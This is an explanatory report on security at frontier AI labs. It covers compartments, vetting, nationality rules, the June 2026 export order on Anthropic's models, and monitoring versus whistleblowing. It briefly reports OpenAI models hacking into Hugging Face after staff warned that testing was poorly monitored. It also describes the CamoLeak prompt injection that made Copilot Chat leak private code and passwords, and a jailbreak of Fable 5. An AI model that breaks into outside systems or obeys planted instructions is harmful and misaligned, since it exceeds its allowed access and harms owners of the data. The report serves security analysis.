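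At ISL2, a researcher's day is close to normal. The company manages her laptop and phone and approves her browser extensions. She can't open the other team's repository, so her manager asks that team's leader, who sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different data. The boundary between teams depends mostly on managers' judgement.

At ISL3, Chen can't use her own devices for research or plug in a USB drive, and software restricts copying and screenshots. She clears her desk before leaving, and security staff occasionally inspect it. Her compartment is called SUMMIT, and she has signed a separate confidentiality agreement for it. The recipe is in a compartment called ALPINE. Neither name reveals what the compartment contains. An ALPINE researcher writes her summary, and the transfer triggers an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material.

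At ISL4, a researcher leaves her phone outside, works without Wi-Fi and is searched on the way out. She can work remotely only from a few approved locations. The company reviews her publications, must approve her trips abroad and, if she handles the most sensitive insights, asks about relationships that someone could use to coerce her. Two ALPINE staff have to approve the summary. Her copy of the summary contains a unique marker, and software restricts every document she writes from it.

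At ISL5, the researcher works in an isolated, shielded building and may have to live beside it. She doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so her request for a summary goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a physical drive. Moving to ALPINE would require a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period.

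Chen gets roughly the same summary at all four levels. The levels differ in how quickly she gets it and whether she can ask a follow-up question, which matters because one answer in research usually prompts another question. If she needs three rounds of answers, she loses a day and a half when each takes half a day, and nearly two working weeks when each takes three days. These times are invented because RAND's report doesn't estimate any.

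One measure at ISL4 could also spoil experiments. To trace leaks, a lab can circulate slightly altered versions of a training recipe or its settings and watch for one to appear outside the lab. An honest researcher may then run an experiment with the wrong numbers, unless the alterations are harmless or kept out of working files.

### What the experts disagreed about

The experts strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, and that people inside the lab are a primary risk. They also largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe both as ordinary good practice with little effect on daily work, but expect the effects to become noticeable at ISL3 and to reshape the whole organisation at ISL4 and ISL5.

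Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought they were essential for defending against hostile states.

Measures that would slow research were the most controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would slow research, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the slowdown. That depends on how valuable a particular insight is and how long it will stay secret, and the team left each lab to judge both.

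### Dividing a training recipe

Suppose a lab's recipe has four parts: data (which text the model learns from and in what proportions), architecture, optimisation (the settings that control how training adjusts the weights) and reinforcement learning, the later trial-and-error stage that rewards success. Of the 200 people who work on the recipe, most need only one or two parts in full:

| Team | People | Needs in full | Can use a summary of |
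|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60 | Data | Architecture, optimisation |
| Architecture | 30 | Architecture, optimisation | Data |
| Optimisation | 40 | Architecture, optimisation | Data |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | Reinforcement learning | The other three |
| Run leads | 10 | All four | – |

Architecture and optimisation are hard to separate because settings that suit one design can make another fail. The reinforcement learning team needs to know roughly what was in the model's earlier training data, or it may reward the model for reproducing memorised answers. The run leads choose the final combination and have to find out why a training run went wrong.

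If each person has a 0.1% chance of stealing per year, the invented rate used earlier, compartments cut the chance that someone leaks the complete recipe from about 18% to 1%. The chance that someone leaks at least one part is still 18%, so in this example compartments make thefts smaller without making them less likely. A rival could also reassemble the recipe by hiring one person from each of the first four teams.

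Restricting information slows research most when teams' choices affect each other. Suppose the lab uses data mix A and a low learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step), and its small test model scores 70. The data team tries mix B, gets 69 and goes back to A. The optimisation team tries a high learning rate, gets 68 and goes back to the low one. Mix B with the high rate would score 75, but neither team has a reason to try it. A researcher who understood both data and optimisation might have guessed that the two changes would work well together.

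The lab could use a shared system that tests combinations under code names and returns only the scores. But four parts with five options each produce 625 combinations, too many to test when each experiment is expensive. Researchers who know what the options are can rule out most combinations without testing them.

The run leads can become a bottleneck too. If each of the other 190 people asks them one question a week and each answer takes half an hour, each of the ten leads spends 9.5 hours a week answering questions, about a quarter of their time. Good written summaries would reduce this. The lab can also avoid giving more people full access. RAND's report suggests software that assembles the sensitive parts only when a job runs and then removes the result, so an engineer can start a training run without reading its full recipe.

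ISL5 would make this arrangement difficult, because it normally allows people in the most sensitive compartments to belong to only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular problem for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The lab would probably have to put the final recipe and all the run leads in a single compartment, making it the most valuable compartment to infiltrate.

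### OpenAI's tents and its shared code

OpenAI has tried compartments, which it calls tents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, describes how the company restricted o1, an early reasoning model, to people it had formally admitted to the project. The tent kept code, data and even conversations from other teams, which reportedly made joint work harder and slower. "You either had everything or nothing," said one person, who added that OpenAI later began admitting more people to only the parts they needed. This is evidence that badly drawn compartments slow work and that a lab can redraw them, but it comes from unnamed sources and includes no figures.

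Much of OpenAI's other work remained widely visible. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with its practices said anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

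Staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, sometimes with top executives and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. That is one former employee's explanation, but any lab would have the same incentive if its rivals spent less on security.

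In August 2026, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. If the figure is right, OpenAI was by then willing to give up some speed. But the reassignment came soon after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, and the company might not have done the same in response to staff warnings alone.

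OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It said that the monorepo contains only some of its code, and doesn't include its model weights or critical details of its models. It added that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that in early November OpenAI also announced a new round of security work with Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had recently broken into Anthropic's systems.

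Both accounts of the monorepo could be true, because a lab can lock away its most important projects and still leave a great deal in shared code that would help a competitor. Outsiders are also a risk. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

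In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". According to Reuters' sources, he shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. The breach could still have been serious if staff discussed GPT-4's technical details in those channels.

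In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that labs should protect algorithmic secrets before weights, because stolen weights would become outdated, while the methods for future systems were already being developed. He thought these secrets could be worth as much to China as making its computing cluster ten or more times larger. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but he estimated that only dozens at each lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough. The lab could isolate and closely monitor those people and tell others only the general idea.

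He accepted that this would slow research. A single lab that works 10% slower falls about five weeks behind its competitors each year, so it has a commercial reason not to act alone. But he argued that the United States would do better to work at 90% of full speed and keep the results secret than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. He also warned that a government would eventually impose strict security, and that adopting it all at once would be much more disruptive for labs.

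The 90% comparison assumes that everything leaks without the controls and nothing leaks with them. A more modest comparison, which is easier to test, looks at the loss of a single secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A secret that halves the computing power needed for training is therefore worth roughly eight months of progress. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of losing one such secret by more than 15 percentage points. If rivals were likely to discover the secret themselves within two months, the reduction would need to be more than 60 points.

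Aschenbrenner's best example of successful secrecy at private companies is quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. The example shows that a research business can be both secretive and profitable. It is weaker evidence about the effects of restricting information between teams, because he doesn't describe how freely researchers at these firms talk to their colleagues.

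He also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist had made an error in the same measurement, and without Fermi's figures to correct it, the German project turned to heavy water, which was less successful. This example supports keeping results from outsiders, but Fermi didn't have to hide his from his own colleagues.

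### The compromise at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is the usual example in arguments about restricting information between teams. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, but its scientists were used to open discussion. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told Groves that technical progress depended on letting the scientists talk across specialities. Oppenheimer won, and set up regular meetings where the leaders of the research divisions shared problems and results.

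Los Alamos was not a fully open laboratory. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's June 1943 memo on sharing information as an attempt to find a middle ground between Groves's "stifling compartmentalization" and the total exchange that most scientists preferred. Secrecy was extreme for everyone except the top scientists. Shapin reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that its goal was an atomic weapon.

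The success of Los Alamos doesn't show that compartments were useless elsewhere in the Manhattan Project. Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many critical components of the project. Factory workers could run equipment without knowing its purpose, but bomb designers needed to know how other designers' parts behaved. AI labs have a similar division between people who maintain computing clusters and people who design training runs.

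The openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, give the Soviet Union a wealth of information about the bomb's design. Shapin writes that Fuchs seems to have known little about producing plutonium, which was done at other sites, so the boundaries between sites may have limited the damage. After Fuchs was exposed in 1950, American officials relied more on political vetting and compartmentalization. According to Shapin, these measures endangered the expansion of the American arsenal just when the weapons laboratories needed as many talented scientists as they could get.

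The comparison is weakest on what keeps researchers from leaving. As AI Frontiers points out, staff at Los Alamos lived in an isolated town and couldn't communicate freely with the outside world, while an AI researcher can join a well-funded competitor. Groves could also promise that the restrictions would end with the war, but AI labs have no comparable end date. He could hide the bomb until August 1945, whereas AI labs sell their models, and customers can work out some of the ideas behind them, such as the value of having a model reason before it answers.

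After the war, some American officials thought it more practical to control uranium than knowledge, because thousands of tons of ore are harder to hide than a formula. That lesson may carry over better to AI labs, since a rival needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training recipe. Much of the engineers' skill is know-how that nobody has written down, so a departing researcher is more useful to a rival than a copy of their notes.

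### Assistants that can read every team's files

An internal AI assistant can leak information between a lab's compartments without anyone breaking a rule. The assistant needs access to the company's code to answer questions about it, and the simplest way to provide this is a single account that can read everything. A researcher who can't open ALPINE's repository might then ask the assistant why a training run keeps failing and receive ALPINE's solution. A code-completion tool might suggest that solution without the researcher asking.

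Outsiders can also exploit this access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, that researchers demonstrated in 2025. Hidden instructions could make the assistant leak code and passwords from a user's private repositories.

AI assistants also make it easier to find sensitive information that used to be protected by being hard to find. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's monorepo was so dense that it may have deterred some attackers, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. An assistant can also combine details from scattered documents. One might name a project, another might show how many chips it uses, and a third might mention a surprising result. A lab that left each document open because it seemed harmless on its own may have to reconsider.

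The main remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it:

1. The system attaches the researcher's identity to each question.
2. The search tool checks the access lists and looks only through files the researcher could open.
3. The model receives passages from those files and writes an answer.
4. The answer inherits the strictest classification of any file it draws on.

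The tool has to check access permissions before the model reads anything. A filter that checks only the finished answer may catch a copied paragraph but miss the same idea in different words. The tool should also hide the titles of restricted files, because they can reveal what another team is working on. In a group chat, it should use only material that everyone present is allowed to see.

File permissions can't restrict access to what a model learned in training, because the weights don't keep each document separate. A lab can leave restricted material out of the training data or train a separate version of the model for each compartment. At ISL2, RAND's report recommends that labs review any use of sensitive insights in training and keep the resulting models within the same security boundary. At ISL4, it rules out coding assistants that run on another company's servers. That would be a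 serious loss for most software companies, but a frontier lab can run its own model on its own machines.

AI can also help find the mistakes that make assistants dangerous. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company uses its models to look for accounts with too many permissions and for unintended connections between systems.

Even with correct permissions, a restricted assistant is less useful to researchers, because it can't warn them that another team has already tried their idea. A lab could let a separate assistant read two teams' compartments and alert only the run leads when the teams are duplicating work. That would recover some of the lost time, but whoever controlled that assistant could learn both teams' secrets.

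## Should access depend on background checks or nationality?

To use compartments, approval rules or split keys, a lab must decide whom to authorize. The first test is whether someone needs the material. The lab can then vet those who do by checking their background, contacts and finances before and during their access. It can also exclude people by nationality, as the US government briefly required Anthropic to do in June 2026.

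### What a background check can find

A background check mostly covers a person's past. It can confirm degrees and earlier jobs, and reveal criminal convictions, debts, a sanctions listing or a stake in another company. It works best against people who misrepresent their history, such as a planted agent with an invented career or an applicant still on a rival's payroll.

A background check at hiring can't reveal what someone will decide to do later. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files three years after Google hired him. A later check might have found his company, Zhisuan, which existed by the end of May 2023, about seven months before Google learned of it. If Google had rechecked him every 13 to 18 months, the chance of a check falling within those seven months would have been roughly 40–55%. The investigators would still have had to search Chinese company records, and the check would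 have come after his main year of copying, which ended on 2 May 2023.

Background checks also turn up facts that are hard to interpret. Debts and relatives abroad can make a person easier to pressure, but nearly everyone who has them is honest, so vetting has the same base-rate problem as monitoring software. It is better to discuss these facts with the person than to refuse access because of them.

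### Matching the check to the access

Vetting is intrusive and predicts poorly, so it makes sense to do less of it where a dishonest employee could do little damage. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes three levels of vetting. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber skills, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire, accept continuous checks, and be judged by the criteria the government uses for security clearances.

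The federal government grades its own jobs in a similar way. Its *PV Basics Fact Sheet* distinguishes vetting for basic access to buildings and computers from vetting for jobs in which a person could materially affect national security.

The SL5 Task Force has a more demanding scheme. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5):

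| Level | Vetting | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and record checks | Confidentiality agreement, monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel, two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

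The lab rechecks people at intervals ranging from every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rechecks them when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern. By comparison, people with clearances under the older federal system typically went five to ten years between in-depth reviews, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*.

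The scheme requires everyone, even staff at the lowest level (SenL-1), to complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form of more than 100 pages that the government uses for national security positions. A company of 3,000 people that rechecked everyone every 18 months would handle 2,000 checks a year. If each took four hours of staff time, the work would fill about four full-time jobs, which a frontier lab can easily afford. The bigger drawback is that a recruiter or a junior engineer has to give an employer the sort of personal history that intelligence agencies collect.

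A file of full background questionnaires on all staff would also be worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A lab that used the full questionnaire only for its top two levels would hold far less sensitive data, and I see little in the threat from ordinary staff to justify collecting more.

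Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even this is enough. They call private vetting inherently limited, because a company can ask the same questions as the government but can check the answers only against lawfully available private sources. Their draft leaves open whether a lab could reach SL5 without classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. It also doesn't settle how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. That matters for retention because if a lab can't verify someone's records in Beijing or Tehran, even a scheme that never mentions nationality could keep that person at a low access level permanently.

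Ordinary security clearances wouldn't solve this. Applicants must need classified information for official duties and have a government agency sponsor them, as RAND explains, but most AI research isn't classified. Clearances are also generally limited to US citizens, so a lab that relied on them would exclude permanent residents as well as people on temporary visas.

### How many researchers a nationality rule would affect

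Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. A nationality rule would cover far fewer people, because that group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions came from China, but this figure has a similar limit. It is based on papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and classifies researchers by where they earned their undergraduate degree, not by citizenship. Just Security applies the same 38% to a different group, everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences.

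Older figures show how the labs came to depend on foreign-born workers. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise et al., 2025) cites a 2020 CSET study in which 66% of the start-ups on Forbes' 2019 list of the 50 most promising American AI companies had an immigrant founder. Of the international students who completed computer science doctorates in the United States in 2017, 87% intended to stay.

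No frontier lab publishes its staff's nationalities. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because it covers one kind of visa and some of those people may have left or become permanent residents.

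### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models. Fable 5 had gone on general sale that week. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to selected organisations. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties.

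In US export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign national employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for all of them. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

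Many people misunderstood who the order covered. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, could no longer use the company's best models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* points out that he was exempt because he holds a green card.

The government was concerned about who might use the models, not about an employee stealing something. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use them, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic believed the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found. The company said the jailbreak exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set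 An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another account, from a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

Commerce eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign national staff. His letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also restored access for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", who had been without the model for two weeks. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that a further letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, including for foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic then restored access worldwide.

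Lawyers still disagree about whether the order was valid. Customers use these models remotely while the weights stay on American servers, and export specialists told Reuters that the regulations don't control remote access. Commerce has long used private letters to impose licence requirements on individual exporters, but a separate article in Just Security calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Because the June settlement covered only those models, the government could send another lab a similar letter at any time.

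### What it did to Anthropic's staff

NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* summarises New York Times reporting that gives the best account of how the order affected employees. Nearly a week after the order, many still didn't know why the government had imposed it, and managers had changed their explanations several times. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Another asked when it would start to look as though the government didn't want the company to exist.

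These reports describe confusion but no resignations, and they don't measure lost work. The lack of reported resignations offers little reassurance to a lab considering a permanent rule, because two weeks is too short for most people to find another job and employees had reason to expect that access would return. People on H-1B visas are also slow to resign, because they have 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period. A low resignation rate among them could therefore hide considerable unhappiness. This dependence is also a security concern, because someone who could lose both job and home at once is easier to pressure.

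Anthropic has since warned investors in its share prospectus that similar government actions could damage its reputation with prospective employees, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman reports. Companies list every plausible danger in such documents, so the warnings show what Anthropic's lawyers considered possible and are not evidence that any of it had happened.

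### Arguments over nationality limits

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reports that officials in Washington had already discussed a wider ban on foreign nationals working on such models, for an executive order on AI, but never put it into a draft. The Information, as cited by Just Security, attributes the omission to industry opposition.

The best argument for limiting access by nationality is that a foreign government can coerce even loyal employees through relatives in their home country. Foreign records are also harder to verify. A nationality rule is quick to apply and doesn't require anyone to judge character.

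But nationality is a poor predictor of who poses a threat. Edward Snowden was an American citizen. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is a permanent resident, so an order like June's would not have applied to him. A naturalised citizen may have more close family in China than a Chinese citizen does. An intelligence service that can no longer place its own nationals can recruit Americans instead.

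Invented numbers can show what a limit might achieve if foreign persons really were riskier. Suppose 100 people can open the weights alone and 30 are foreign persons. Each of the 30 has a 0.3% chance per year of stealing them, three times the rate for everyone else:

| Who can open the weights | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 14.8% |
| Only the 70 who aren't foreign persons | 6.8% |
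| Ten people with the greatest need, three of them foreign persons | 1.6% |
| Only the seven of those ten who aren't foreign persons | 0.7% |

Even with the assumed threefold difference in risk, choosing people by need reduces the risk much more than choosing them by nationality. Excluding the last three people still helps, so the case for a nationality limit is stronger for a handful of custodians than for a whole research staff. But the threefold difference is a guess, and court cases can't supply the true ratio because they partly reflect whom investigators chose to watch. At a rate of 0.3%, 997 of every 1,000 people excluded would have done nothing wrong.

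Chinese researchers excluded from American labs' best models might also move to Chinese labs, taking with them some of the knowledge the limit was meant to keep from China.

### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. For example, an engineer who explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague in the same American office is treated as having exported it to China.

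Organisations manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out written rules on who may see controlled material and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Most employees never touch controlled material, so the plan need not restrict them.

Just Security recommends that AI labs adopt such plans but change what they monitor. A conventional company can log who opens the files that hold controlled information. A powerful model can generate controlled information when someone asks the right question, so a lab would have to log what employees ask and what the model answers. It would also have to trace indirect use. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a foreign national can reach a controlled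 model through an internal tool or an AI agent that passes requests to it.

If a lab wants a Chinese citizen to work on a project that involves controlled technology, it must apply for a licence for that person. A colleague from a partner country may qualify for an exception, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The application includes the employee's résumé, which officials examine for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee has to stay off the controlled work until the licence arrives. If the material falls under the stricter arms-export rules, officials have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security proposes keeping such employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, without barring them from the model altogether.

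For other cases, Just Security borrows a test from the arms rules for "substantive contacts": regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with their agents or nationals. This is fairer than a ban because it is based on conduct and people can be cleared. Read literally, however, it would flag almost any Chinese researcher who regularly calls home. Whether it differs from a nationality limit in practice depends on how many of those people the reviewers approve. A lab could publish that number for its staff, along with the usual waiting time.

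### Government help and California's law

A week before Lutnick's letter, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". The government thus offered to help labs employ foreign researchers safely, and then barred those researchers from using two of the models.

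This kind of help could fill the gap that worries Thiergart and colleagues, because agencies hold intelligence that private investigators can't buy. It could also avoid a legal obstacle. When an employer commissions an outside report on someone's character or background, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company wouldn't want to show a suspected agent what investigators know.

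Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either would make counterintelligence easier, but the right to see a report also protects honest people. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, and a researcher whose name matches a suspect's could lose their career because of a clerical error without learning why. A lab that accepts secret recommendations should at least have someone independent who can see the evidence and reverse a mistake.

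*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists personnel vetting among the areas that need cooperation with government, but it isn't among the ten that experts scored highest for importance. Information sharing ranked second and public-private partnerships sixth. Congress has also shown interest, through a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act that ClearanceJobs describes as calling for an AI security playbook, which would cover insider threats and clearance decisions.

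### What earlier crackdowns did to scientists

The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, and ended it in February 2022 after complaints that it had treated academics of Chinese descent as suspects. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, mostly in the programme's last months. About 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them.

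Scientists who think about leaving may not leave. Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' affiliations through a database of more than 200 million papers and found a steady rise in moves from the United States back to China. The rise began before 2018, and Chinese universities were offering better pay and laboratories over the same period, so the initiative can't account for all of it. The survey is stronger evidence that scientists were afraid than the affiliations are that fear made them leave. Professors also faced criminal investigation, which is far more frightening than an employer's questionnaire.

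Some people have also left the United States because of immigration rules. In a CSET survey cited by Oschinski and colleagues, one-third of the AI doctorate holders who had left said immigration constraints were highly relevant to their decision.

Wen Ho Lee's case is closer to a frontier lab's situation. Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999 amid suspicion that he had spied for China, and he spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for mishandling restricted data, and the judge apologised for how the government had held him.

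Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories, which already relied on them. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, former members of Congress whom the Energy Department asked to review security at Los Alamos, reported that year that morale and productivity there had suffered badly. They blamed the Lee case together with a wildfire and an investigation into missing hard drives, so nobody can isolate the effect of the case. The case does show that suspicion of one employee can affect people who never met him, including prospective applicants.

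### The polygraph

Congress responded to the spying scare by ordering polygraph tests for thousands of staff at the weapons laboratories. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Lee's own tests cast doubt on its reliability. The Energy Department's examiners concluded that he had passed in December 1998, but the FBI later disagreed.

The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth well above chance but well below perfection when investigators ask about a specific incident and the people tested haven't learned to beat the test. Screening employees is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. The review concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on for screening.

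Its worked example supposes 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports:

| How the examiners set the threshold | Spies who fail | Honest employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the first setting, the agency would have to investigate about 200 people for every spy it found. At the second, eight of the ten spies would pass, and the agency might then trust them more than before. The test can still deter some people or frighten them into confessing because it seems more accurate than it is.

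In 2003 the Energy Department proposed cutting mandatory polygraph screening from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500 in the most sensitive posts. Most AI labs couldn't copy even the smaller programme, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from screening their staff with lie detectors.

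## How can a lab watch for theft without silencing staff who raise concerns?

A lab that monitors its staff for theft also collects much of what it would need to identify a whistleblower, an employee who reports danger or wrongdoing. Thieves and whistleblowers may both open files outside their usual work, keep copies, use encrypted apps and talk to outsiders. For example, a log can record that an employee copied an internal safety report at midnight, but not whether the copy was meant for a competitor or a regulator.

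US trade-secret law distinguishes whistleblowing from theft by who receives the secret and why. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, employees aren't liable for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Monitoring software can rarely determine the recipient or the purpose, because an encrypted message to a lawyer looks much like one to a competitor.

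### How fear reduces warnings

Staff warnings can be valuable. Months before OpenAI's newest models hacked into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring those models in testing, according to a letter by House Democrats that cites the New York Times (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

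People may keep quiet just because they think someone is watching. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by more than a fifth after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance, although reading them was legal. An employee who reports a manager risks far more than a Wikipedia reader but also has a stronger reason to act, so the size of the effect at a lab is unknown.

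Even a moderate drop in willingness to speak matters when few people know about a danger. By the formula Nevo used for theft, if *n* people know and each would report it with probability *q*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With invented values for *q*:

| People who know of the danger | Chance of a report if *q* is 30% | Chance of a report if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% |
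| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% |

Access rules and compartments make a warning less likely because fewer people know about any one danger. A lab with strict compartments therefore has the most reason to avoid frightening those few people out of speaking up.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that its security team called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had proposed the upload limits on model weights. They found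 that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on the encrypted app Signal.

The company fired all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the story.

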